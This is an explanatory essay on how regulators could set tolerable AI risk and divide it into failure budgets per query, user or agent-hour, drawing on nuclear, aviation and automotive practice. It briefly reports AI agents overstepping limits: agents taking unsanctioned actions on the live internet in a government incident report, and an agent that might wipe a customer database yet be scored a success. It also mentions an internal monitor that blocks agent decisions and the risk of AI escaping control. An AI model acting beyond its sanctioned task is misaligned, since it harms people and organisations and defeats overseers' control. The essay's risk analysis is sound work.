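The main argument of Koessler and colleagues in favour of risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, much of which falls on people outside the company. A capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or overlook a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also allow a common unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons alike. Without one, a developer may unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one capability than from another. (Koessler and colleagues concede that good risk estimates would reveal this even if nobody set a threshold.)

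A company that estimates a risk before deciding how much is acceptable has a strong incentive to accept the estimate. If it sets the limit first, it must either act on an estimate above that limit or openly break its own rule. A risk threshold also leaves engineers free to find the cheapest effective safeguard, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly, but the regulator then needs a lot of expertise to check whether each company's estimates are sound.

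The chief objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, which Koessler and colleagues accept as the main limitation of their proposal. Critics also compare general-purpose AI to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which harms count. They suggest concentrating on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible instead. Others object that setting a limit means putting a value on human lives and on future generations, about which people disagree. Koessler and colleagues respond that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

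A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. These rest partly on judgement, so a company can lean towards the answer it wants and still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators verify the figures or require outside assessors who each estimate only one step of a scenario. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider how attackers acquire the material and another how they release it.

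Splitting the work makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but small biases still compound. If five assessors each estimate their step at half its true probability, the product is 32 times too low. The company, or whoever combines the steps, also decides what dependence to assume between them. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat such factors as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others.

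Even honest estimates may be too low. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it stays within one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. An enforceable budget per query would be much stricter, so their advice currently counts against one, although they would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved. Their caution is most convincing for rare disasters,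 and less so for harms that happen often enough to count.

### Figures that AI regulators could borrow

Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. An AI regulator could do the same, but the available figures measure different things.

| Source of the limit | What it counts | Figure | What a yearly total for AI would still need |
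|---|---|---|---|
| Many regulators' limit on individual risk | One person's chance of death in a year | 10⁻⁶ | The number of people exposed |
| UK nuclear regulation | A member of the public's chance of death per plant-year | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ | The number of people exposed, and an AI equivalent of a plant |
| Dutch nuclear regulation | Accidents that kill 1,000 people | 10⁻⁹ per year | A decision on whether the limit covers one model or all of them |
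| California's SB 53 | Events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None | A probability |

The most widely shared limit on individual risk is one in a million per year. If everyone were exposed right up to that limit, it would permit 60 deaths a year in a country of 60 million people, and 8,000 a year in a world of eight billion. The upper British limit of one in 10,000 would permit a hundred times as many.

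These totals are larger than any the nuclear regulators considered, because a power station puts few people at the maximum risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its individual limit to people within one mile of a plant. A popular AI model could put almost everybody at the maximum risk, so a regulator who copied the individual limit would accept far more deaths than the same limit allows around a reactor.

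Other limits concern single events that kill many people, and regulators disagree about them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ per year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator who borrowed one of these limits instead of the other would change every resulting failure budget by a factor of 100,000.

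The Dutch nuclear regulator has a formula that becomes stricter as accidents get larger:

permitted probability per year = 10⁻⁵ / N², for an accident that kills 10 × N people

The formula allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per year for an accident with ten deaths (N = 1), and up to 10⁻⁹ for one with 1,000 deaths (N = 100). The death toll is 100 times higher but the permitted probability is 10,000 times lower, so the expected number of deaths falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per year. The regulator deliberately tre

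ats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total. Applying the formula to an AI disaster that killed a million people would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

A tolerance stated in expected deaths doesn't distinguish everyday harm from catastrophes. A hundred separate deaths from bad medical advice and a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people both come to a hundred expected deaths. A regulator who wanted to treat them differently would need at least two totals, one for each kind of harm.

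### Three ways to justify a total

#### Comparison with what exists

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. American nuclear regulators compared atomic power with coal. The rules for driverless vehicles work similarly, since a robotaxi does a job that human drivers already do. But no single human occupation or older product provides a benchmark for everything a general-purpose model does, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts.

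Developers instead tend to estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves, risk can build up without anyone exceeding a limit. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than its predecessor, the tenth could carry about 2.6 times the original risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies compare themselves with competitors, each could also justify recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

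They also want regulators to state any added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. Dangers that AI itself creates, such as a system escaping human control, have no earlier level to compare with, so all of the risk counts as added risk.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

A second approach, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), has developed from British safety law since 1974. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

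ALARP suits a technology whose safeguards are improving, because a risk that was acceptable last year may become unacceptable once a cheap filter can remove it. Critics call the test vague and say it encourages excessive caution. It is also hard to turn into a failure budget, because the middle band contains no fixed number to divide. A regulator could divide the upper limit, but would first have to choose that limit on other grounds.

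#### Weighing benefits against harms

A regulator could also tolerate more harm from a more useful technology. The International Maritime Organization has guidelines for ships that follow this approach. Maritime regulators took the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied it to shipping. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

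If a regulator tolerated one death for every $500 million of revenue (an invented figure), an AI industry that earned $50 billion a year would be allowed 100 deaths a year. Unlike a fixed yearly limit, this allowance would grow with use, so doubling sales would raise it to 200. But if companies halved their prices and use stayed the same, the allowance would fall from 100 to 50 even though nobody had lost any benefit, and free models would have no allowance.

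Koessler and colleagues note that revenue misses some of the most important benefits of AI, such as advances in basic science. They still think it may be necessary to weigh costs and benefits systematically, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis, which they think suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify.

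### Who has the right to choose

Government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, according to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. AI companies mainly govern themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit for AI, because the people who would be harmed have no say in a company's decisions and the company profits from a lax limit. Levy and Perl also want a public authority to set the numerical limit.

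A government agency needs more than its public status to be legitimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public when it set its safety goals in 1983, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends deliberation among companies, governments, researchers and civil society. AI companies have done little consultation of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored almost all of them zero for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance.

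Workshop participants brought together by Jackson and colleagues expected wide consultation to make a threshold more legitimate, but also to make agreement harder and open the process to pressure from interested parties. They considered an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. They also noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk.

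National borders also make it harder to set a limit. A company in one country can offer a model worldwide, and somebody in a second country can use it to attack a hospital in a third. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. A national regulator that tolerates 60 deaths a year can claim to speak for its own citizens, but not for people in other countries who might be killed.

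A limit on total risk also doesn't restrict who bears it. American rules for oil and gas facilities set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator might likewise refuse to accept all 60 deaths being among teenagers in distress, even if the total stayed within the limit.

### Sharing one total

A limit that applies to each company separately doesn't cap the total risk. If twelve developers may each impose a yearly risk of one in a million on every citizen, a citizen's combined yearly risk can reach twelve in a million. The British nuclear limit applies to each plant, so it doesn't cap the total either. A society that wants to cap the total has to set one limit for all companies together and divide it among them.

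Giving every developer an equal share of the tolerable risk would be simple, but it would hold popular products to a stricter standard per query. Suppose a regulator tolerates 100 serious incidents a year and allows ten developers ten each. A developer with 80 percent of all use would have to be 40 times safer per query than one with 2 percent. Shares in proportion to use would hold every developer to the same standard per query, but the regulator would have to recalculate them whenever customers switched models or a new company entered the market.

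Developers and regulators would also need a rule for deciding whose share a harm counts against. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. But if a fraudster could have used any of three similar models, each developer can say that the harm would have happened anyway, so it counts against nobody's share. A yearly accounting period could also miss harms such as an attack with biological weapons, which might take several years to prepare.

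The total is easiest to divide among kinds of harm when they are measured in the same unit. For rocket launches, the FAA used to set separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company with little toxic risk can now use more of the allowance for debris.

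AI harms include deaths, financial losses, discrimination and the erosion of public trust. A regulator could weight and add them, but the weights would have to set how many wrongful loan rejections count as much as one death. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' safety policies mostly judge each risk separately and leave the combined risk unaddressed. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise very safe. Some industries let an operator offset a higher risk in one place with a reduction elsewhere, which is easier to defend when both are risks of the same injury. A regulator could avoid comparing different harms by setting a separate total for each kind, but it would then have to choose and justify several totals, and no one has yet settled on even one.

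## What budget per query, per user or per agent-hour would follow?

There is no official total to divide, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a regulator tolerates one catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills thousands of people, in 10,000 years from a widely used AI service. Suppose it also tolerates 100 deaths a year from everyday failures such as bad medical advice. If every failure causes the harm its budget covers, the budgets range from about one failure in three million agent-hours for everyday deaths to one in nine quadrillion queries for catastrophes.

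### How much use there is to divide by

People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That rate amounts to about 9.1 × 10¹¹ queries a year.

Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian report from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg, puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at over 1.2 billion, up from about 700 million when the messages were counted. If the new users write as often as everyone else, the daily total is now closer to 4.3 billion messages, and the budget per query should be about 40 percent lower than the one below. This difference matters little because the budget is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

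Figures for agents are scarcer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. If that many agents ran all year, they would work 30,000 × 8,760 hours, or about 2.6 × 10⁸ agent-hours. This is one platform inside one company, so a regulator dividing up a tolerance for the whole industry would have to count many more agent-hours.

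### The division

For the catastrophe and the query, the formula gives

10⁻⁴ per year / (9.1 × 10¹¹ queries per year × 1) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per query

The 1 is the harm given failure, which means that every failure leads to the catastrophe. The table repeats the calculation for the other units, and for failures that cause a catastrophe, or a death, only once in every thousand or every million failures. In each row, the whole tolerance goes to one kind of use, so a regulator who wanted one total to cover both chatbots and agents would have to split it between them first.

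| Tolerance | Unit of exposure | Units per year | Budget if every failure does the harm | If one in 1,000 does | If one in a million does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe in 10,000 years | Query | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| | User, per year | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | Agent-hour | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
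| 100 deaths a year | Query | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | User, per year | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.083 |
| | Agent-hour | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.38 |

Some of these limits are far stricter than any in transport, but others are not. The catastrophe budget of 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ per agent-hour is about 2,600 times tighter than aviation's limit for a single failure condition. The allowance of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per agent-hour is nearly four times looser than the EU's suggested figure for driverless vehicles, because the example divides the full allowance of 100 deaths among only 30,000 agents.

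The budget varies by six orders of magnitude across the table depending on the harm given failure, which is poorly known for most uses of a chatbot. For example, a chatbot might give someone a wrong drug dose. Most people who receive one will ignore it, or a pharmacist will catch it. If one wrong dose in a million kills, the service can give out about 270,000 a day and stay within 100 deaths a year, but only about 270 a day if one in a thousand kills.

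A failure rate copied from aviation, rather than derived from a tolerable total risk, can be much too lax for AI because people use AI so often. *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, a web page of reference figures for people who delegate work to AI, takes a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and multiplies it by the 30 seconds that a typical AI task lasts. The result is about 10⁻⁹ critical failures per task. At 2.5 billion tasks a day, or almost a trillion a year, this rate permits two or three failures a day as serious as a fatal airliner accident.

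The same page puts the real rate of critical failure in AI at 10⁻⁴ per task, without a source. If "critical" still meant a fatal accident, ChatGPT would cause 250,000 fatal accidents a day, so the figure must describe much milder failures.

### What each unit leaves out

#### Queries

One query may be a request for a synonym, while another may start weeks of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave nine parallel agents one research problem, and they spent 800 cumulative hours on it. The catastrophe budget for the whole project is a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the work counts as 800 agent-hours, but nearly three million times smaller if it counts as one query.

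The amount of work behind a request also changes over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A fixed limit per query would have allowed roughly half as much risk per minute in those sessions by the end of the period, even though nobody had decided to tighten it.

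A count of chat messages also leaves out requests that software sends directly to a model. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute for customers whose software does this (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 1,000 tokens per task, the figure in *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, that is about 22 billion tasks a day, or nearly nine times the number of ChatGPT messages. If the tolerance was meant to cover this traffic too, the budgets per query in the table are almost ten times too high. Tokens would be a fairer measure of the amount of work, but they track harm badly, because a harmless novel of 100,000 tokens would count 10,000 times as much as a fatal instruction of ten.

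Developers could also get around a per-query limit by splitting a task into more queries. For example, a model might write a treatment plan in response to one request and make a fatal error in one plan in a million. If the developer redesigns the product to ask nine follow-up questions, and each reply counts as another query, the death rate drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per query, but just as many patients die.

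A regulator could respond by recalculating the budget per query whenever the number of queries changes. If every developer splits each task into ten queries, the number of queries rises tenfold, the budget falls to a tenth, and nobody gains. But if only one developer does so, its failure rate per query falls to a tenth while the common budget falls by much less, so that developer gains and its competitors face stricter limits. Counting completed tasks instead of queries would remove most of the incentive to split them, but it requires a clear definition of where a task begins and ends.

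Older safety standards avoid some of this by matching the unit to the pattern of use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has one scale for systems in continuous use and another for systems that are rarely used. Its strictest level allows roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour on the first scale and 10⁻⁴ per use on the second. These limits are equivalent for a device that operates once every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. Applying the per-use limit to ChatGPT would allow 250,000 failures a day.

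#### Users

A budget per user comes closest to the limits on individual risk that other industries apply, but it treats light and heavy users alike. Somebody who sends 200 messages a day is exposed 1,400 times as much as somebody who sends one a week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. An unchanged model could therefore exceed its budget per user as its customers came to use it more.

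Companies define "user" differently. OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT in a week, whereas Google and Meta count the people who use their assistants in a month, so the totals aren't comparable, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. Someone who opens an app once a month is always included in the monthly count but usually not in the weekly one. Dividing the same tolerable total risk by the larger monthly count therefore gives a stricter budget per user for the same service.

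Still, the user is the natural unit for some harms. If a lonely teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months, there may be no single message that anyone would call a failure, so counting failures per query would miss the harm.

#### Agent-hours

Failures per agent-hour depend on how fast the agent works. If a developer doubles an agent's speed without changing how reliably it does each task, its failures per hour double. An agent that works slowly or sits idle for part of the hour looks safer, even if it is no more reliable at each task.

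Counting decisions would deal with speed. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, according to Mint. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, and the catastrophe budget comes to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision whether the agent works fast or slowly. (Anthropic's monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or about one per thousand agent-hours. That is not a failure rate, because a monitor can stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones.)

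Neither unit accounts for what the AI can access. An hour spent reading public websites counts the same as an hour controlling a hospital's drug pumps, and most decisions in either job can't hurt anybody. A narrower unit might work better, such as payments sent, files deleted or doses changed. Aviation has the same problem, because flight hours are a poor measure for failures that arise only at take-off. A regulator that used narrower units would end up with a different one for each kind of harm.

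### Does an agent's risk stay constant from hour to hour?

A budget per agent-hour treats hours as interchangeable. Eight agents working for one hour each use as much of the total budget as one agent working for eight hours. That is right only if the risk in each hour, which statisticians call the hazard, doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard roughly fits the evidence. The data came from the research organisation METR, which ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and estimated how long each task takes a person. In Ord's model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, so its success rate falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

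P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time only on tasks at most about one-seventieth as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so by this formula it would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 51 seconds or less.

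Ord thought that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole. He warned that the fit was only suggestive and might not extend to other tasks. Success rates fell somewhat faster on easy tasks than the formula implies. Under the formula, an agent should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the data, puts that length at between a sixth and a quarter of the half-life.

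In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports another researcher's fit of the same kind of data to a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall:

P(success) = exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

The scale s sets how long the agent lasts, and the shape k sets how its hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents k clustered around 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just begun.

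This conclusion may rest on a statistical illusion, a possibility Ord himself raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk per hour and the other half a 50 percent risk, and that these risks stay constant as the agent works. The agent will complete 74.5 percent of one-hour tasks, 61.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 54.8 percent of three-hour tasks. Read as a single curve, these figures imply that the hourly risk falls from about 25 percent to 17 and then 11, even though no task gets safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates plotted against task length can't distinguish a hazard that falls during each task from a mix of easier and harder tasks. An apparently falling hazard is also compatible with a constant or rising one.

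Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed about as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so the two attempts both succeed about as often as a single attempt at a task shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For all five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

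The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Zhao could test five leading models by comparing runs from different batches, and three showed the same pattern, but none of ten did in an analysis restricted to tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. A task's difficulty may simply grow faster than the time a person needs for it.

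It is unsettled whether the hazard rises or falls during a session, but the effect on a budget is limited. An eight-hour session carries about 3.5 times the risk of its first hour if k is 0.6, eight times if the hazard is constant, and about 23 times if k is 1.5, an invented figure for a rising hazard. A regulator who tested agents for an hour and multiplied by eight could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of two or three. That error is worth correcting, perhaps by setting separate budgets for short and long sessions, but it is small compared with the millionfold uncertainty in harm given failure.

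Two other gaps between this research and a failure budget are probably larger. First, Ord's hazard rate is per hour the work would take a human, not per hour the agent runs. If an agent does an hour of human work in six minutes, its failure rate per agent-hour is ten times the human-time figure. Second, the failures in METR's data are mostly unfinished or incorrect work. An agent that gives up on a bug has failed the task without harming anyone, while one that fixes the bug but wipes the customer database in the process may be scored as a success. Success rates also don't indicate whether dangerous actions cluster early or late in a session.

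### Sharing the total among uses

A general-purpose model has many uses, and one tolerance has to cover them all. Aviation regulators divided their tolerable risk equally among a hundred assumed failure conditions. Suppose the AI regulator likewise lists ten uses and allots each ten of the 100 tolerated deaths.

Tutoring makes up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages, according to UNU, so its allowance of ten deaths works out at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per query. It will almost certainly never need that allowance. If questions about drug doses make up 1 percent of messages (an invented figure), the same ten deaths work out at 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per query, ten times as much, only because people ask them less often. Dividing the deaths in proportion to use would give every query the same allowance, whether it is about fractions or insulin.

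A deadlier use already gets a tighter budget because the calculation accounts for harm given failure. Weighting the shares by severity would also cut that use's share, which counts severity twice. A regulator might choose this if it regards one large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths in separate incidents, but it should do so deliberately.

Access affects the failure budget in much the same way. An agent that drafts bank transfers for a person to approve can fail more often than one that sends them itself, because the person will catch some of the mistakes. If the person catches 99 out of 100, harm given failure is 100 times lower, so the budget is 100 times higher.

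The car industry has a rough version of this in its safety standard ISO 26262, which Lohn describes. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in the situation, and how easily the driver can keep control. Only a hazard with the worst grade on all three falls in the strictest class, which Lohn equates to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Lohn adds that more automation leaves the driver less able to help, which pushes some systems into stricter classes. An AI agent would likewise move into a stricter class if its user stopped checking the transfers.

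The formula, however, does not account for benefit. The regulator could move nine of the ten deaths allotted to tutoring to questions about drug doses, on the grounds that good answers save lives where doctors are scarce. The total would stay at 100 deaths, and the dosing allowance would rise to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per query. But the people who die from wrong answers may not be the ones who benefit from right ones, and a developer that wants a larger share has an incentive to overstate how many lives its product saves.

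*Cross-Domain Benchmarks* recommends a more mechanical rule for AI, called Euler allocation, which comes from finance. Each component of a portfolio is assigned the amount it contributes to the total risk, and these amounts add up to the total. This helps a bank see where its risk comes from. Applied to expected deaths, however, the rule assigns each use the deaths it already causes, so the most dangerous use gets the largest allowance.

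Any scheme with unequal shares also requires someone to sort queries into categories. Researchers can do this well enough to estimate that a tenth of messages are tutoring, but a limit has to apply to particular messages. A student nurse who asks for help with homework on insulin doses is asking for both tutoring and medical information, and after the transfer of nine deaths, the limits for those two categories differ by a factor of 190.

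## What counts as a failure of a general-purpose model?

The student nurse's question is hard to categorize, and it can be just as hard to decide whether the model's answer was a failure. A regulator can't limit failures until somebody has defined them. Aviation engineers define failures by working through a list of the airplane's functions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list. The rates that developers and testers have published mostly measure warning signs and broken rules rather than harm.

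### How engineers list an airliner's failures

An airliner's functional hazard assessment covers functions such as slowing the airplane on the runway. This function could fail because the brakes don't work or because they come on during take-off. For each failure, the engineers work out the effect on the airplane and the people in it, then choose a severity class. They allow for circumstances that make the effect worse, such as bad weather, and for anything that reduces it, such as a second system that can do the same job.

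The FAA also tells manufacturers to consider functions together, because losing two at once can be worse than losing either alone. For example, a burst hydraulic line that weakens the brakes may also disable the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the airplane after landing. Engineers also examine individual pieces of equipment, because a pressurised bottle can explode and injure somebody even if every function of the airplane still works.

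None of this proves that the list is complete. The FAA calls identifying and classifying failures "necessarily qualitative", and it relies on experienced engineers to notice what is missing. But the manufacturer decides what the airplane is for, and passengers can't change what the brakes are used for after it enters service.

### One correct answer, three failure rates

Users keep giving chatbots new tasks. A developer could define a single function, such as "answer the user's request", but its failures would range from a clumsy word choice to someone's death, so they couldn't share one severity class or one budget.

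*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard engineering definition of failure as a departure from "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior". A brake has a detailed specification, but people's expectations of a chatbot are mostly implicit and vary from person to person.

Suppose somebody asks how much methotrexate adults take for rheumatoid arthritis, and the model correctly replies that 15 milligrams once a week is a typical dose. A pharmacy student copies the answer onto a flashcard, which harms nobody. A patient whose doctor prescribed that dose feels reassured. Another patient misreads the answer and takes 15 milligrams every day, which can be fatal. Even the weekly dose can kill someone whose kidneys are failing.

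Say that 100,000 people receive this answer and four of them die (both numbers are invented). The model's failure rate depends on the definition:

| Definition of failure | Failures per 100,000 answers | Harm given failure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains a false statement | 0 | Undefined, because there are no failures |
| The answer leads to a death | 4 | 1 |
| The answer omits warnings about daily use and kidney disease | 100,000 | 0.00004 |

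The last two definitions imply the same four deaths, so the basic formula works with either. Anyone who reads the answer can see that a warning is missing, but the developer must estimate how often a missing warning leads to a death. Counting deaths instead avoids that estimate, but the developer will seldom hear about them because the conversation ends before the patient takes a tablet. The first definition is the easiest to check, but it leaves out all four deaths.

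Bloomfield and Rushby trace many disasters to analysts who drew a system's boundary too narrowly, around only the machine and its operators. They expect AI to make this mistake more common, because software that handles natural language becomes more embedded in society than its designers anticipate.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which people could disagree about what counts as a failure. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist", in an exchange of almost 1,800 pages, while her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Even if every reply in such an exchange were kind and recommended professional help, some people would say the system failed because nobody who could have intervened found out. Others would object to a chatbot that reports private conversations. The failure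 rate depends on how this disagreement is settled, and engineers can't settle it by measurement.

### Where the FAA does without a probability

Aviation has met this problem on a small scale. The FAA sets no failure probability for evacuation equipment, and it treats some single failures of the wheel brakes in a similar way. A brake failure that is harmless on a long, dry runway may be deadly on a short, wet one. The FAA says the circumstances are so diverse that no structured analysis could determine how often such a failure would occur or what would result. A separate rule therefore requires that, after a single failure in the brake system, the airplane can still stop within twice its normal braking distance.

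An AI regulator could also limit effects. It might forbid an agent from paying out more than $200 a day without a person's approval, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. It might also require a model to ask about kidney disease before discussing a patient's dose of methotrexate. The regulator can set such rules without estimating how users will behave, and an inspector can check whether the developer has followed them.

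The precedent has limits. The exempt equipment is a small part of an airplane, and most of the other systems have failure budgets, whereas the same reasoning could exempt most of what a chatbot does. An evacuation slide, unlike a chatbot, has one function, so a manufacturer can inflate it many times and count the failures. The FAA's practice supports using design rules where nobody can define the scenarios, but it doesn't show how to set a failure budget for those scenarios.

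### What the published rates measure

Three sets of figures come closest to failure rates for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of mental distress. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude models might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes agents that went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations.

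| Source | What it counts | Rate | Who or what graded it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | The company's detection system | A precursor |
| OpenAI | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages | The company's detection system | A precursor |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | An AI model | A precursor |
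| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% of conversations | An AI model | Probable harm |
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 10 of 122 runs | Automated scans and experts | A breach of the task's limits |

#### Users in distress

The OpenAI figures in the table describe what users write, and a user can be in distress even if the model has done nothing wrong. The figures are closer to a measure of exposure than to a failure rate, because they show how often the model faces situations where a bad reply could be dangerous. They also depend on the unit counted. Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15 percent of weekly users but in only 0.03 percent of messages.

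OpenAI also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated 91 percent of the new model's replies as complying with company policy, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Applying the 9 percent failure rate to the 0.05 percent of messages that show suicidal thoughts would therefore give an unreliable estimate, about 110,000 bad replies among 2.5 billion messages a day.

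OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies in such conversations fell by 65 percent in real traffic. It gives no starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 0.01 percent to 0.0035 percent. A regulator can tell from the figure that the model improved, but not whether it meets a failure budget.

The figures are also getting old. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announces tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new rates. In August 2026, NPR still used the 0.15 percent rate from autumn 2025, which comes to 1.35 million people at 900 million users a week.

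#### Distorted beliefs and regretted messages

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Reality distortion counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot or supplied fabricated information.

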